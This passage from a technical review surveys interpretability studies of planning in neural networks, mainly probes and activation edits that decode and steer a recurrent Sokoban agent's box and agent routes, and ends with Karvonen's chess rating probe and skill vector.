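For each layer, Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe with only 160 weights to predict a square's label from the layer's 32 numbers at that square. They used 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 others for testing. As a baseline, they trained a probe on the raw board at the same square.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could get high accuracy by always giving that answer. The researchers instead used the F1 score, which for each value of the label is

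F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's "right" answers that are correct, for example, and recall is the share of the true "right" squares that it finds. Averaging over the five values gives each direction as much weight as "never". The results were:

| Probe's input | Agent label | Box label |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
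| Agent's memory, one square | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Agent's memory, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

The ranges cover the three layers. The one-square baseline is weak, because its only input is whether the square has a box, a wall or something else on it. But the comparison shows that the memory for a single square contains a good deal of information about what will happen there later, even though that depends on boxes and walls elsewhere. Adding the eight neighbours improves the score only slightly.

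The agent's activations also encode the direction of future visits and pushes. Probes that predicted only whether a visit or push would happen did only a little better than those that also predicted its direction.

Unlike the random network in the Leela study, the baseline doesn't show how much of this depends on training. Bush and colleagues partly make up for this by probing the agent as it trained. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 million steps. However, a barely trained agent also behaves erratically, which makes its future behavior harder to predict from any input.

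### How the map develops

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded labels as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to join into continuous paths from boxes to targets. The paths often had gaps or errors, with more in the agent's walking routes than in the box routes. The researchers infer that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent should walk there.

To see whether the map improves with time, they ran 1,000 episodes in which they made the agent stand still for five steps, which adds 15 ticks. The F1 scores rose over those ticks in all three layers. The labels come from what the agent did afterwards, so the map moved closer to the agent's later behaviour.

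A set of specially built levels ties this to the agent's success. Each has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another target in its entrance. The agent starts next to a second box, which it can push straight onto the entrance target, but this blocks the corridor and loses the level. The researchers made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted how many steps of standing still the agent needed to solve at least half:

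| Corridor length | Extra steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

The network takes about one more step, or three ticks, for every four squares of corridor. This would make sense if it extended a route back from the far end at a little over one square per tick. The decoded maps from five of the longest levels fit this account. At first they show the agent pushing the nearby box onto the target. A path then grows back from the end of the corridor, and when it reaches the entrance, the map instead shows the box moving out of the way.

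In other hand-built levels, the box routes grew forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, or in several places during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to a bidirectional search running in parallel. They also found routes being revised. One decoded route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A longer route replaced it a few ticks later. In another level, two boxes' routes initially led to the same target, and then the route of the box that had an alternative changed.

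Bush and colleagues take such corrections as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, which their definition of planning requires. But the examples are few and come from levels designed to show the effect. A network could also repair a map by local rules, such as erasing any arrow that leads to a dead end, without comparing two complete plans.

The network's responses to wall changes during an episode suggest something of this kind. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another in all five published examples. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, it switched in three examples and kept the longer route in two, although a search that kept comparing alternatives should have found the shortcut in all five. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network marks some routes as complete and stops working on them.

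### Writing a different plan into the agent

The probes also provided a way to change the map. A probe has a list of weights **w**ₖ for each value k of a label, and the researchers added that list to the square's activations **g**:

**g**′ = **g** + **w**ₖ

This raises the probe's score for k by the sum of the squared weights. If the network uses the same encoding as the probe, it should now treat the square as having label k.

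They tested this in levels where a short and a long route lead to the same result. In one set, the agent chooses between two routes to the part of the board with the boxes, and in the other, between two routes for a box. Each set has 25 designs, rotated and reflected to make 200 levels. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares along the short route at every step. They also added a direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had entered that square or pushed the box off it. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they used random lists of weights of about the same overall size.

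| Levels | Weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes worked surprisingly often. Their success rates are averages over five random probes, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for the agent's path in layer 3, so some probes must have worked often and others hardly at all. One likely reason for the high averages is that the intervention alters every square of the short route, so almost any disturbance there might drive the agent to the other route. The result for box routes in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random changes almost never worked there.

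Leaving out the "never" part lowered the success rate, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The agent's path seems to depend heavily on which squares the map rules out. Adding the weights too strongly also lowered success, probably because it put the network in a state that doesn't normally occur.

Another experiment by Bush and colleagues comes closest to the test missing from the chess studies. They built 200 more levels in which a careless push blocks a corridor. The agent solved none of them without extra time. They then changed the agent label on one square, the target in the corridor's entrance, so that it marked the agent as stepping through that square into the corridor. The agent then solved many of the levels, most reliably when they made the change in layer 2. They had edited a later step, and the agent changed an earlier push to make that step possible.

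Changing the box label to push the box aside also worked in layer 3, but in layer 2 it did no better than random changes. The experiment shows that the two labels have different effects in different layers. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between its planned steps somewhere around the second layer, but this is a guess about the mechanism.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a close copy of the original agent and also found a probe whose directions change the agent's actions. Neither result depends on an unusual network. Bush and colleagues found similar labels in an agent with one layer and nine ticks, one with nine layers and one tick, and one with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. In the last agent, the box labels were easiest to decode around block 10 and the agent labels around block 16, which again suggests that the box routes come first. Interventions also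 worked in these agents, although the researchers had to make the added weights four times as large in the two with more layers.

### No timed list of actions

A more obvious way to store a plan would be as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues tested for this by training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Each probe took a layer's whole memory of 2,048 numbers as input and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a one-square probe.

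Probes for the agent's next actions did only slightly better than probes that received the raw board. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't plan by forming an ordered list of actions. The small advantage over the baseline could come from the map, since some of the agent's next actions are easy to guess from it.

The network's current memory and the board nevertheless determine the agent's future actions. The trained agent always takes the action with the highest score, and Sokoban has no element of chance, so running the network forward would produce the whole sequence. The negative result concerns only the form in which the information is available. To find the next action from the map, a linear probe would have to locate the agent and follow the arrow leading out of that square, ignoring similar arrows elsewhere. It can't do this because it only adds up contributions from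 all the squares.

The map leaves out some information that a list would contain. It shows two boxes going to two targets but not which box goes first. If the agent will cross a square twice, the map records only the next crossing, and the later one appears after the first has happened. So the plan that Bush and colleagues decoded is a set of future steps, partly ordered by how the paths connect, and the network determines the timing as it goes.

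Probes for the timed list found almost nothing, but probes with far fewer weights found a plan in the same activations. A researcher who had tested only the timed list might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

### Routes on a board with no agent

Bush and colleagues also gave the network boards from which they had removed the agent, leaving the boxes, walls and targets in place. Without an agent on the board, the network's actions could not move anything. Its training had included no such boards.

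The network still formed box routes. In the five examples Bush and colleagues show, arrows spread over the first six steps and joined boxes to targets, much as on ordinary boards. In some levels of this kind, the routes later disappeared, and after many steps the probe detected no plan. They report the disappearance as a curiosity they can't explain.

Every one of these arrows is false as a forecast. No box will ever move, so the correct label for every square is "never". The researchers trained the probe on the agent's own future behaviour, but it seems to detect routes that the network works out from the layout of boxes, walls and targets, whether or not the agent is there to follow them.

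This evidence is limited because a network's behavior on a board unlike any in its training may reveal little about what its activations represent on normal boards. The examples also show only box routes, so the network might not represent walking routes when the board has no agent. On ordinary boards, the box routes take some account of the agent. In several of the corrected plans, the first route failed because the agent could not have got behind the box to push it.

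The corridor levels suggest the opposite interpretation. The map in these levels at first shows the losing push, which the agent will make if it gets no extra time. A map of the best solution would leave that push out. But the push is also the agent's next action, which any policy network has to encode somewhere, so this is weaker evidence of a forecast than it first appears.

Both results make sense if the map is a proposed solution that the agent normally carries out. It matches the agent's behaviour because it helps produce that behaviour, as the interventions show. The agent follows a poor proposal and fails, and the network still produces a proposal when there is no agent. On this view, the map doesn't need to identify the agent as the one who will push the boxes.

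### Predicting an agent that isn't supposed to plan

Activations that help predict an agent's later actions may not contain a plan. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) is useful for checking this because it includes one agent as an example of an agent that doesn't plan.

Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, by trying out actions in a learned model of the puzzle. The other two were the recurrent agent of Guez and colleagues and IMPALA, an ordinary network trained by rewards, with no memory. For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. This network received the current board and action, either alone or with information from inside the agent.

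With up to 50,000 training examples, adding the line of play that MuZero's search had examined most raised prediction accuracy from 40% to 87%. Adding the recurrent agent's memory or IMPALA's activations improved accuracy only moderately.

Chung and colleagues offer two explanations for the moderate improvements. The activations may contain plans, or they may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. If IMPALA doesn't plan, the second explanation must account for its result, and could also account for the recurrent agent's similar result. Better prediction from activations would then be evidence of a plan only if it clearly exceeded what the same method achieves on an agent that doesn't plan.

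However, the researchers classed IMPALA as non-planning because agents of its kind have no model or planning algorithm and usually do badly at planning tasks. They didn't examine its internal activations. Its network was built from residual blocks, like that of the memoryless agent in which Bush and colleagues later found and changed box routes. That agent had a different network and trained for ten times as long, but Bush and colleagues' findings make it unsafe to assume that IMPALA had no plan. A better comparison would be an agent in which researchers had already used interventions to look for a plan and found none.

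The test was also hard for the recurrent agent. The agent had trained for only 25 million steps, when the map that Bush and colleagues describe would still have been forming. Predicting five actions in order requires information about timing, which the map lacks. Chung and colleagues used a much more powerful predictor than a linear probe, but it had at most 50,000 examples from which to learn to turn a map into a sequence.

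They also tried to predict whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps, but the activations of the recurrent agent and IMPALA didn't help at all. The colour had no effect on the reward, so these agents may not have represented it.

Chung and colleagues got their most accurate predictions for both agents by running a copy of the agent for five steps in a learned model of Sokoban and giving the result to the predictor. This method didn't use the agents' activations, yet it worked even better than reading MuZero's plan, as long as the model was accurate. When they made the model worse, for example by shrinking it, its predictions of actions generally lost more accuracy than those based on explicit plans. An outside observer can therefore predict an agent's actions very well without finding any representation of those future actions inside it.

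### AI agents study the same question

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) describes an investigation of the recurrent agent by six AI agents. These were built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and worked together in a simulated research community called Station. They were given the Sokoban environment and a trained recurrent agent, and were asked whether such agents form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. They had no internet access and were not given the findings of Bush and colleagues.

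Du and Chung had divided those findings into 11 parts. Over three runs, the AI agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. They did best at finding labels that probes could decode, and less well at describing how plans develop and at changing the Sokoban agent's behaviour through its activations. They missed the finding that routes grow both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. A language model did the scoring, but one of the original study's authors checked six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with 64 of the model's 66 judgements.

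This gives some support to the main findings, but it isn't an independent replication. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and the setup came from the original study. The models may also have been trained on the original paper, which appeared in early 2025. But recall can't explain the whole result, because other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6.1% to 19.2%. The missing result on two-way search is weak evidence either way. Two-way search was one of the claims that Bush and colleagues supported mainly with selected examples, and the AI agents may not have looked for it in the right way.

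Du and Chung examined the records of the less successful systems and found that many had chosen unsuitable things to probe for early on. This left those systems with little basis for their later work on plans and interventions.

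## Sokoban: how the plan is built and which part of it steers the agent

Bush and colleagues showed that rewriting the decoded map can change what a Sokoban agent does, but they tested this in levels built for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits at ordinary moments in hard levels, and compared the box labels with the agent labels. Some of the same researchers later traced how the network's weights build the map.

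### Two tests for a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan causally represented if it passes two tests. Let z be the network's present activations, sₖ the state of the game at a future step k, and m a simple model such as a linear probe. The first test is prediction. On average, the model should give the action that the agent takes at step k:

aₖ ≈ m(z, sₖ)

The second test is causality. If researchers change z so that m gives a different action, the agent's later action should change to match.

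Because m receives the future state as well as the present activations, it can use the future positions of the agent and the boxes to look up the arrow on the relevant square. A network can therefore meet the definition without storing a timed list of actions, the form of plan that Bush and colleagues looked for and did not find. The definition also allows hypothetical future states, so it covers conditional moves, but the prediction tests use only states that the agent reached.

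The agent has the same design as the main agent in the earlier studies. It trained for 2 billion steps, eight times as many as Bush and colleagues' agent, and lost 0.1 points per step instead of 0.01. It solves 99.3% of ordinary levels but only 42.8% of the hardest set. The researchers used the hardest set for their probes and left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then.

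Fifty steps before a box moved, the probe for box directions predicted the right direction over 90% of the time. This figure covers only moves that took place, so predictions of moves that never happened don't lower it. The F1 score, which does penalise those false predictions, was 86.4%. A network doesn't need memory to represent moves this far ahead. In a feedforward network, which has no memory, a similar probe predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

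### Box directions steer better than agent directions

Bush and colleagues changed the map by adding a probe's weights to the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen level α:

**h**′ = **h** + **p** × max(0, α − **h** · **p**) / ‖**p**‖²

Here **h** is the list of activations on one square and **p** is the probe's list of weights for that direction. If the activations are (1, 0) and the weights are (1, 2), the score is 1. To raise it to 11, the formula adds 10 × (1, 2)/5 = (2, 4). The activations become (3, 4), and the score is 3 + 8 = 11. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

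They did this for four probes. Two predict the next direction of a box or of the agent on each square. The other two predict which box the agent will next push and which target it will next fill.

| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average effect on the agent's action | Best of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
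| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe predicts slightly better than the agent-direction probe, but using either one to edit the network's activations rarely changes what the agent does. This is another case where information can be decoded from the network but there is little evidence that the network uses it.

The last column needs some care. The researchers noticed that the network often failed to follow an edit that would leave a box stuck, for instance against a wall when its target was elsewhere. So they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. But three attempts will succeed more often than one in any case. If each attempt at changing a box's direction worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of three would work in

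1 − 0.507³ ≈ 87%

of cases, which is more than the observed 82.5%. For agent directions, the same calculation gives 19.8%, close to the observed 20.7%. The higher scores therefore don't show that the network was rejecting bad pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues offer a simpler possibility for some failures, which is that they edited only one square and the activations elsewhere still encoded the old plan.

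The network also keeps recomputing its plan. In a nearly empty level, the researchers used box directions to guide the agent along a detour for four steps. When they stopped, the agent worked out a shorter route and took it.

### Walking in circles

This agent has no action for standing still. Sometimes it walks in a cycle without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and propose that training reinforces it because it gives the plan time to develop.

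They found 13,702 cycles in levels of medium difficulty, most of which began in the first five steps. In hard levels, they compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode. When a cycle began, the F1 score for box directions was 51.1%, compared with 68.1% at the matched steps. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles. The decoded plan also grew faster, by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37.

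A poor plan has more room to improve, so we would expect some of this difference even if pacing had no function. Two interventions provide better evidence. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. The researchers also replaced individual cycles with waits of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, so it had apparently needed the time rather than the movement.

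Six steps of waiting raised the share of medium levels the agent solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. On the levels it solved only after waiting, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it did not wait.

Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new agents that could choose to do nothing. Agents still lost 0.1 points for each move, while the penalty for doing nothing was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 points, depending on the agent. Agents with a smaller penalty for doing nothing did it more often and walked in cycles less. The total number of steps spent doing nothing or walking in cycles stayed about the same. The agents solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

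This supports the view that training rewards delay, but it doesn't establish that the network detects an unfinished plan and decides to wait. An incomplete map could contain conflicting arrows, and an agent following them might wander until the conflict disappears. Something similar happens in one of the researchers' own levels, where the agent has two equally good paths, takes three steps along one, then walks back and takes the other. Extra time would prevent this sort of cycle too.

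They also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. Its F1 score was 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes, so a linear probe can read little information about pacing from the activations. This result does not show whether the network monitors its own state when the agent paces.

### No value found for each plan

Taufeeque and colleagues had some evidence that the network considers alternatives. In one level, the decoded map first showed a box going down and to the right, and later showed a different route. To show that the network searches, they also needed to find that it assigns a value to each plan.

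The researchers first probed for the number that the value head computes for the position. A probe with access to the whole board predicted it almost perfectly, with an r² between 97.7% and 99.7% depending on the layer. Probes with access to only one square reached between 41.0% and 79.2%. The researchers checked whether these one-square predictions corresponded to the values of different plans and found no such pattern.

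A probe could predict the value head's output without comparing plans. When the researchers averaged the activations over the board before giving them to the probe, r² was still at least 95.2%. They suggest that the probe was indirectly counting the squares on the agent's future route. Every step lowers the agent's reward, so the route's length largely determines the value.

They also compared the agent with A*, a conventional search program that finds shortest solutions. If the agent searched in a similar way, levels where A* had to examine more positions should also require more waiting, but there was little correlation. In this first study, they concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search by comparing plans, though they noted that it might be using a different heuristic from A*.

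### The channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the same trained network without relying on probes to find the plan. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and labeled 75.

They checked the labels by changing activations at 10,000 steps of play to try to make the agent take a different action. The causal score is the share of steps at which this worked for at least one alternative action.

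| Channel group | Number | What the channels mark | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Future movement in two or more directions | Not reported |
| Next action, local | 4 | The agent's next action, on the agent's own square | 98.9% |
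| Next action, spread out | 4 | The same action, on every square | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | Not reported |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown | Not reported |

Changing the box and agent channels together scored 88.1%, hardly more than changing the box channels alone.

The channel labels are approximate. The researchers tried to reconstruct each channel's activations from a list of present objects and future moves. For box channels, the correlation between the reconstruction and the real activations averaged 66%, compared with 21% using only the present objects. The future moves clearly matter, but a channel also contains information its label leaves out, such as routes the network later rejects.

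Some channels are short-term, covering roughly the next ten steps, while others cover steps 10 to 50. Suppose one box will move right across a square and another will later move down across it. A short-term channel holds "right" while a long-term channel holds "down". After the first box has passed, "down" moves into a short-term channel. So the network represents some events beyond the next one on a square, which the map that Bush and colleagues decoded couldn't capture because its labels record only the next event.

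To test where the network keeps its plan from one step to the next, the researchers removed the memory of selected channels. They replaced these channels' activations with those the network would produce if it started with an empty memory and saw only the previous board. The channels could still compute something in a single step, but they lost anything built up earlier. Doing this to the 59 box, agent and combined channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of this difference is due to the larger number of channels in the first group, but removing the memory of a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

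In another ablation, Taufeeque and colleagues tested where each layer holds its memory. Bush and colleagues had read the plan from the cell states, but replacing those states with their averages at the start of every step reduced performance by only about 21%. Replacing the layers' outputs in the same way left the agent unable to solve any level. In this network, the outputs seem to carry most of the plan from one step to the next, although the cell states contain much the same information.

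### Building a route on a small board

One of the levels that the researchers built has a single box and two equally good routes to the target. A simplified version is enough to show how the network builds a plan. Take a 3 × 3 block with a wall in the middle and open floor around it, so that the agent can get behind the box:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (box) | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 (wall) | 6 |
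| 7 | 8 | 9 (target) |

The agent can push the box down through 4 to 7 and then right through 8 to 9, or right through 2 to 3 and then down through 6 to 9.

Write R(x) for the activation of the "right" channel on square x, and D(x) for the "down" channel. Ignoring the other directions and the functions that keep the numbers within bounds, each tick changes R(x) to roughly

a·R(x) + b·R(left of x) + c·R(right of x) + d·D(above x) + board(x) − e·D(x)

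The letters a to e stand for positive weights, and board(x) is a signal from the objects on the board. The real network spreads this computation over several channels and layers. Kernels are small tables of weights that link a square to its neighbours, and the following steps show what they do.

1. **Starting.** The signal from the box activates both "down" and "right" on square 1. The signal from the target activates "right" on 8 and "down" on 6, the two pushes that would put the box on the target.
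2. **Extending forwards.** A box pushed right from 1 lands on 2 and by default keeps going, so the weight b activates "right" on 2. The "down" channel extends from 1 to 4 in the same way.
3. **Extending backwards.** For a box to be on 8 and moving right, it could have come from 7. The weight c therefore activates "right" on 7, and the "down" channel likewise extends back from 6 to 3. Both routes are now complete.
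4. **Turning.** A box pushed down from 4 lands on 7, where it could turn right. The weight d adds to "right" on 7 for this reason. It is smaller than b, so a route turns mainly where it can't continue straight.
5. **Stopping.** Without a limit, "right" would spread from 8 past the target. Negative signals at targets, walls and other obstacles cancel the excess.
6. **Selecting.** Square 1 now has two active directions, and the weight e makes each one reduce the other. The stronger direction survives.

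As an invented example, suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and at each tick each value becomes 1.5 times itself minus half the other. The values become 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42, then 0.66 and 0.34, then 0.82 and 0.18. The gap doubles at each tick, so a tiny initial advantage soon decides which direction wins. In the real level, "down" wins because its channel reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does. Both routes are visible by the second tick, and the network has resolved the conflict on the box's square by the end of the second step. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

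The same kernels also remove dead ends. If square 3 is also a wall, the "right" channel becomes negative there, and the weight c carries this negative value back to square 2 and then to square 1. The route through square 2 weakens, and the route through square 4 replaces it.

The researchers tested this on a 20 × 20 level in which a route growing back from the target first runs into a wall. Normally the negative activation at the wall travels back along the route to an earlier junction, and another branch grows. When they forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the planned route went straight through it. They then searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan collapsed next to a square with negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure partly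 to competition between directions, which also produces negative activations in short-term channels.

To follow a route, the network has to turn box pushes into agent moves. An agent that pushes a box down must stand on the square above it, so one kernel copies "down" from a box channel to an agent channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also extend their own paths from the agent to the box. Four other channels pick out the direction on the agent's square, and four more spread it over the whole board, where the final part of the network reads it. After each move, signals from the new positions of the agent and the boxes erase the direction the agent has just followed.

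### Larger boards and other networks

In their first study, the researchers replaced the last part of the network with small probes so that it could play on boards of any size. It solved zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, no matter how long it waited. The later analysis found that it failed because activations fade as a route gets longer, and the network had learned weights just strong enough for small boards. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40 × 40 level, the route got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

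The researchers also looked for the same structure in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Using an automatic method that labels each channel by how well it predicts future moves, they found 21 to 28 box channels and six to eight agent channels in each network, compared with 31 and seven in the original. These counts differ from the ones in the table because the method also labels some of the combined channels. All four networks had long-term and short-term channels and kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most had mutual suppression between directions.

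In the original network, this suppression appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. The result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all five networks share an architecture whose grid-shaped memory and local connections make a map of arrows an easy solution to learn, and a transformer might learn a different one.

### When the agent's own directions matter

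Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's path in over 90% of their trials, but in those levels the agent was choosing how to walk to the area with the boxes and wasn't pushing anything along the way. This may explain why their result seems to contradict the low scores for agent directions.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that agent channels affect the next action only when the agent is not pushing a box. This may be because the network copies information from box channels to agent channels. During a push, editing the agent channel leaves the box channel unchanged, so the box channel still supplies the original direction. When the agent is walking without pushing, there is no push direction to override the edit.

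The test included both walking and pushing steps, so the 53.2% score combines the two. If edits to agent channels always worked when the agent walked and never when it pushed, about 47% of the tested steps would have to be pushes. That is possible, but the explanation remains untested without separate scores for walking and pushing.

It also doesn't account for the whole difference from the first study, by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which the agent-direction probe scored only 20.7% even with three attempts. The editing methods also differ, since Bush and colleagues changed the whole short route and the first study changed a single square. A probe trained to predict may also put weight on activations that the network doesn't use for this purpose. Editing the channels directly worked better than editing through the probe for both boxes and the agent.

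One of the simple levels from the first study supports the reconciliation. The agent was again only walking, and it had turned back after three steps when given two equal paths. Editing the agent directions on the first step was enough to make it commit to either path.

The network therefore works out where boxes should go, derives the agent's pushing moves from that, and uses separate routes to move the agent from one push to the next. In hard levels, changing the plan for a box is the most effective way to change what the agent does.

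### Does activation strength act as a value?

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels work like a value function, which a conventional search program uses to estimate how good each position or plan is and choose among them. In the Sokoban network, the strength of an activation determines which branch survives. Obstacles lower the activation, this reduction spreads back along the route, and the direction with the strongest activation suppresses the others.

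This result is compatible with the earlier failure to find a value for each plan, because the first study looked for separate plans' reward predictions, like those of the value head. The second study found a quantity that selects between plans, which may or may not predict reward.

In one experiment, researchers built a level with a route of 13 squares and another of seven, and wrote both into the network's memory with only two squares missing from each. Both routes reached the target, and the network kept the longer one because it arrived with a higher activation. At 0.1 points per step, the six extra pushes would lower the score by at least 0.6 points. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter had two, the network kept the shorter one.

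So the strength of a route depends on how soon and how strongly its parts connect, not on its total length. On ordinary boards this hardly matters, because routes grow at a limited speed from both ends and the shorter one usually connects first. The network therefore tends to choose short routes without computing their length.

Calling this simply a value function would be misleading, because a strong activation both marks a direction as part of the plan and helps that direction win over the alternatives. Raising the activation changes both at once, so the interventions can't separate an evaluation from the plan being evaluated. The network also has a separate value head, which the researchers think counts active squares in the path channels, but they don't describe it as choosing between routes.

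Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues vary in how strongly they describe their findings. The slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, list "sort of a value function" among the findings. The abstract of the conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), describes a "planning-like algorithm" and doesn't mention a value function. The abstract's more cautious wording better matches the experiment with two routes.

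### Is the network an optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues also make the larger claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. That definition requires both internal search and an explicitly represented objective.

The evidence that the network searches is fairly good. It produces alternative routes, extends them with valid moves, abandons dead ends and keeps one route when several are available. The first study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare plans. That now looks too negative, at least for the route of a single box. The evidence is also stronger than in any of the chess studies, because the researchers traced the alternatives, and how the network chooses between them, to particular weights.

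An explicit objective is harder to find. Some channels mark the targets, and routes grow towards them, but the preference for short routes exists only in how the kernels work. Nothing in the published analysis corresponds to a score for a finished solution. One could test for a more explicit goal by editing the target channels to mark an empty square, without changing the board, and checking whether the network builds a complete plan to push a box there.

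*a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier post from the same line of research, describes a network that starts at the dead ends of a maze and rules out passages until only the path between two points remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too limited to tell us much about more capable systems. The Sokoban network is a richer example because it has to deal with boxes, pushes and conflicts between routes, but its goals are also limited to getting boxes onto targets.

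In the two-route experiment, the network departed mildly from its training objective. Training penalised every step, but the network chose the route that connected more strongly. The researchers call the difference benign, and they had to give the network an artificial starting memory to expose it.

The network builds a route for each box separately, and the researchers don't know how it coordinates the boxes or decides when to switch from one to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can alter which plan the network selects for no apparent reason. In one level from the first study, two boxes are close to the same target. The agent pushes one onto it, pushes it off to make room for the other, and repeats the exchange indefinitely. Such failures are rare, but a search that evaluated complete solutions should not keep swapping the boxes.

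## Networks that represent the player: strength and side

The plans that researchers have decoded from Leela and the Sokoban agents consist of squares, moves and pushes, and don't describe the player who will carry them out. Other game networks carry information about the player, such as its strength or which pieces belong to it.

### A rating estimated from the moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained language models on 16 million Lichess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models' only task was to predict the next character. Karvonen never gave them the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

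A linear probe could nevertheless recover information about the ratings. Karvonen first trained one to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, since a player's strength is hard to judge earlier. The probe was wrong by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. The gap was small because most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close. Karvonen therefore trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. On the larger, 16-layer model, it was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on the random network.

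To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The result is a skill vector, a list of 512 numbers. Karvonen added it to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played Stockfish at its weakest setting, which is roughly 1300 Elo. These are the larger model's win rates over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win:

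| Start of the game | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drops in performance are weak evidence, because almost any disturbance can make a network play worse. Karvonen did, however, keep the changes small enough that over 98% of the network's moves stayed legal. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is much harder to explain as a side effect of disturbing the network.

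Karvonen's explanation is that 20 random moves look like those of very weak players, so the model continues the game as such players would. The rating probe supports this, since it put 99.4% of 4,000 such games in the low group. Unfamiliar positions may account for some of the lost strength, but the vector restored much of it without changing the position or the weights.

The rating was easiest to decode after the last layer, while the position of the pieces was easiest to decode around layer 12. Karvonen suggests that the model first computes the board state and a range of possible moves, and that the rating then influences which move it selects. The experiments don't test this order directly.

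### Why imitation requires a rating

Players of different strengths choose different moves in the same position, so a model that predicts human moves does better if it can estimate who is playing. Its best prediction is

P(move | game so far) = Σ P(rating | game so far) × P(move | position, rating)

with the sum taken over all ratings. Suppose strong players find a certain sacrifice 80% of the time and weak players 20%. If both are equally common and the game so far gives no clue, the best prediction is 50%. If the earlier moves make it 90% likely that the player is strong, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Training therefore rewards the model for estimating the rating, even though the rating is not one of its targets.

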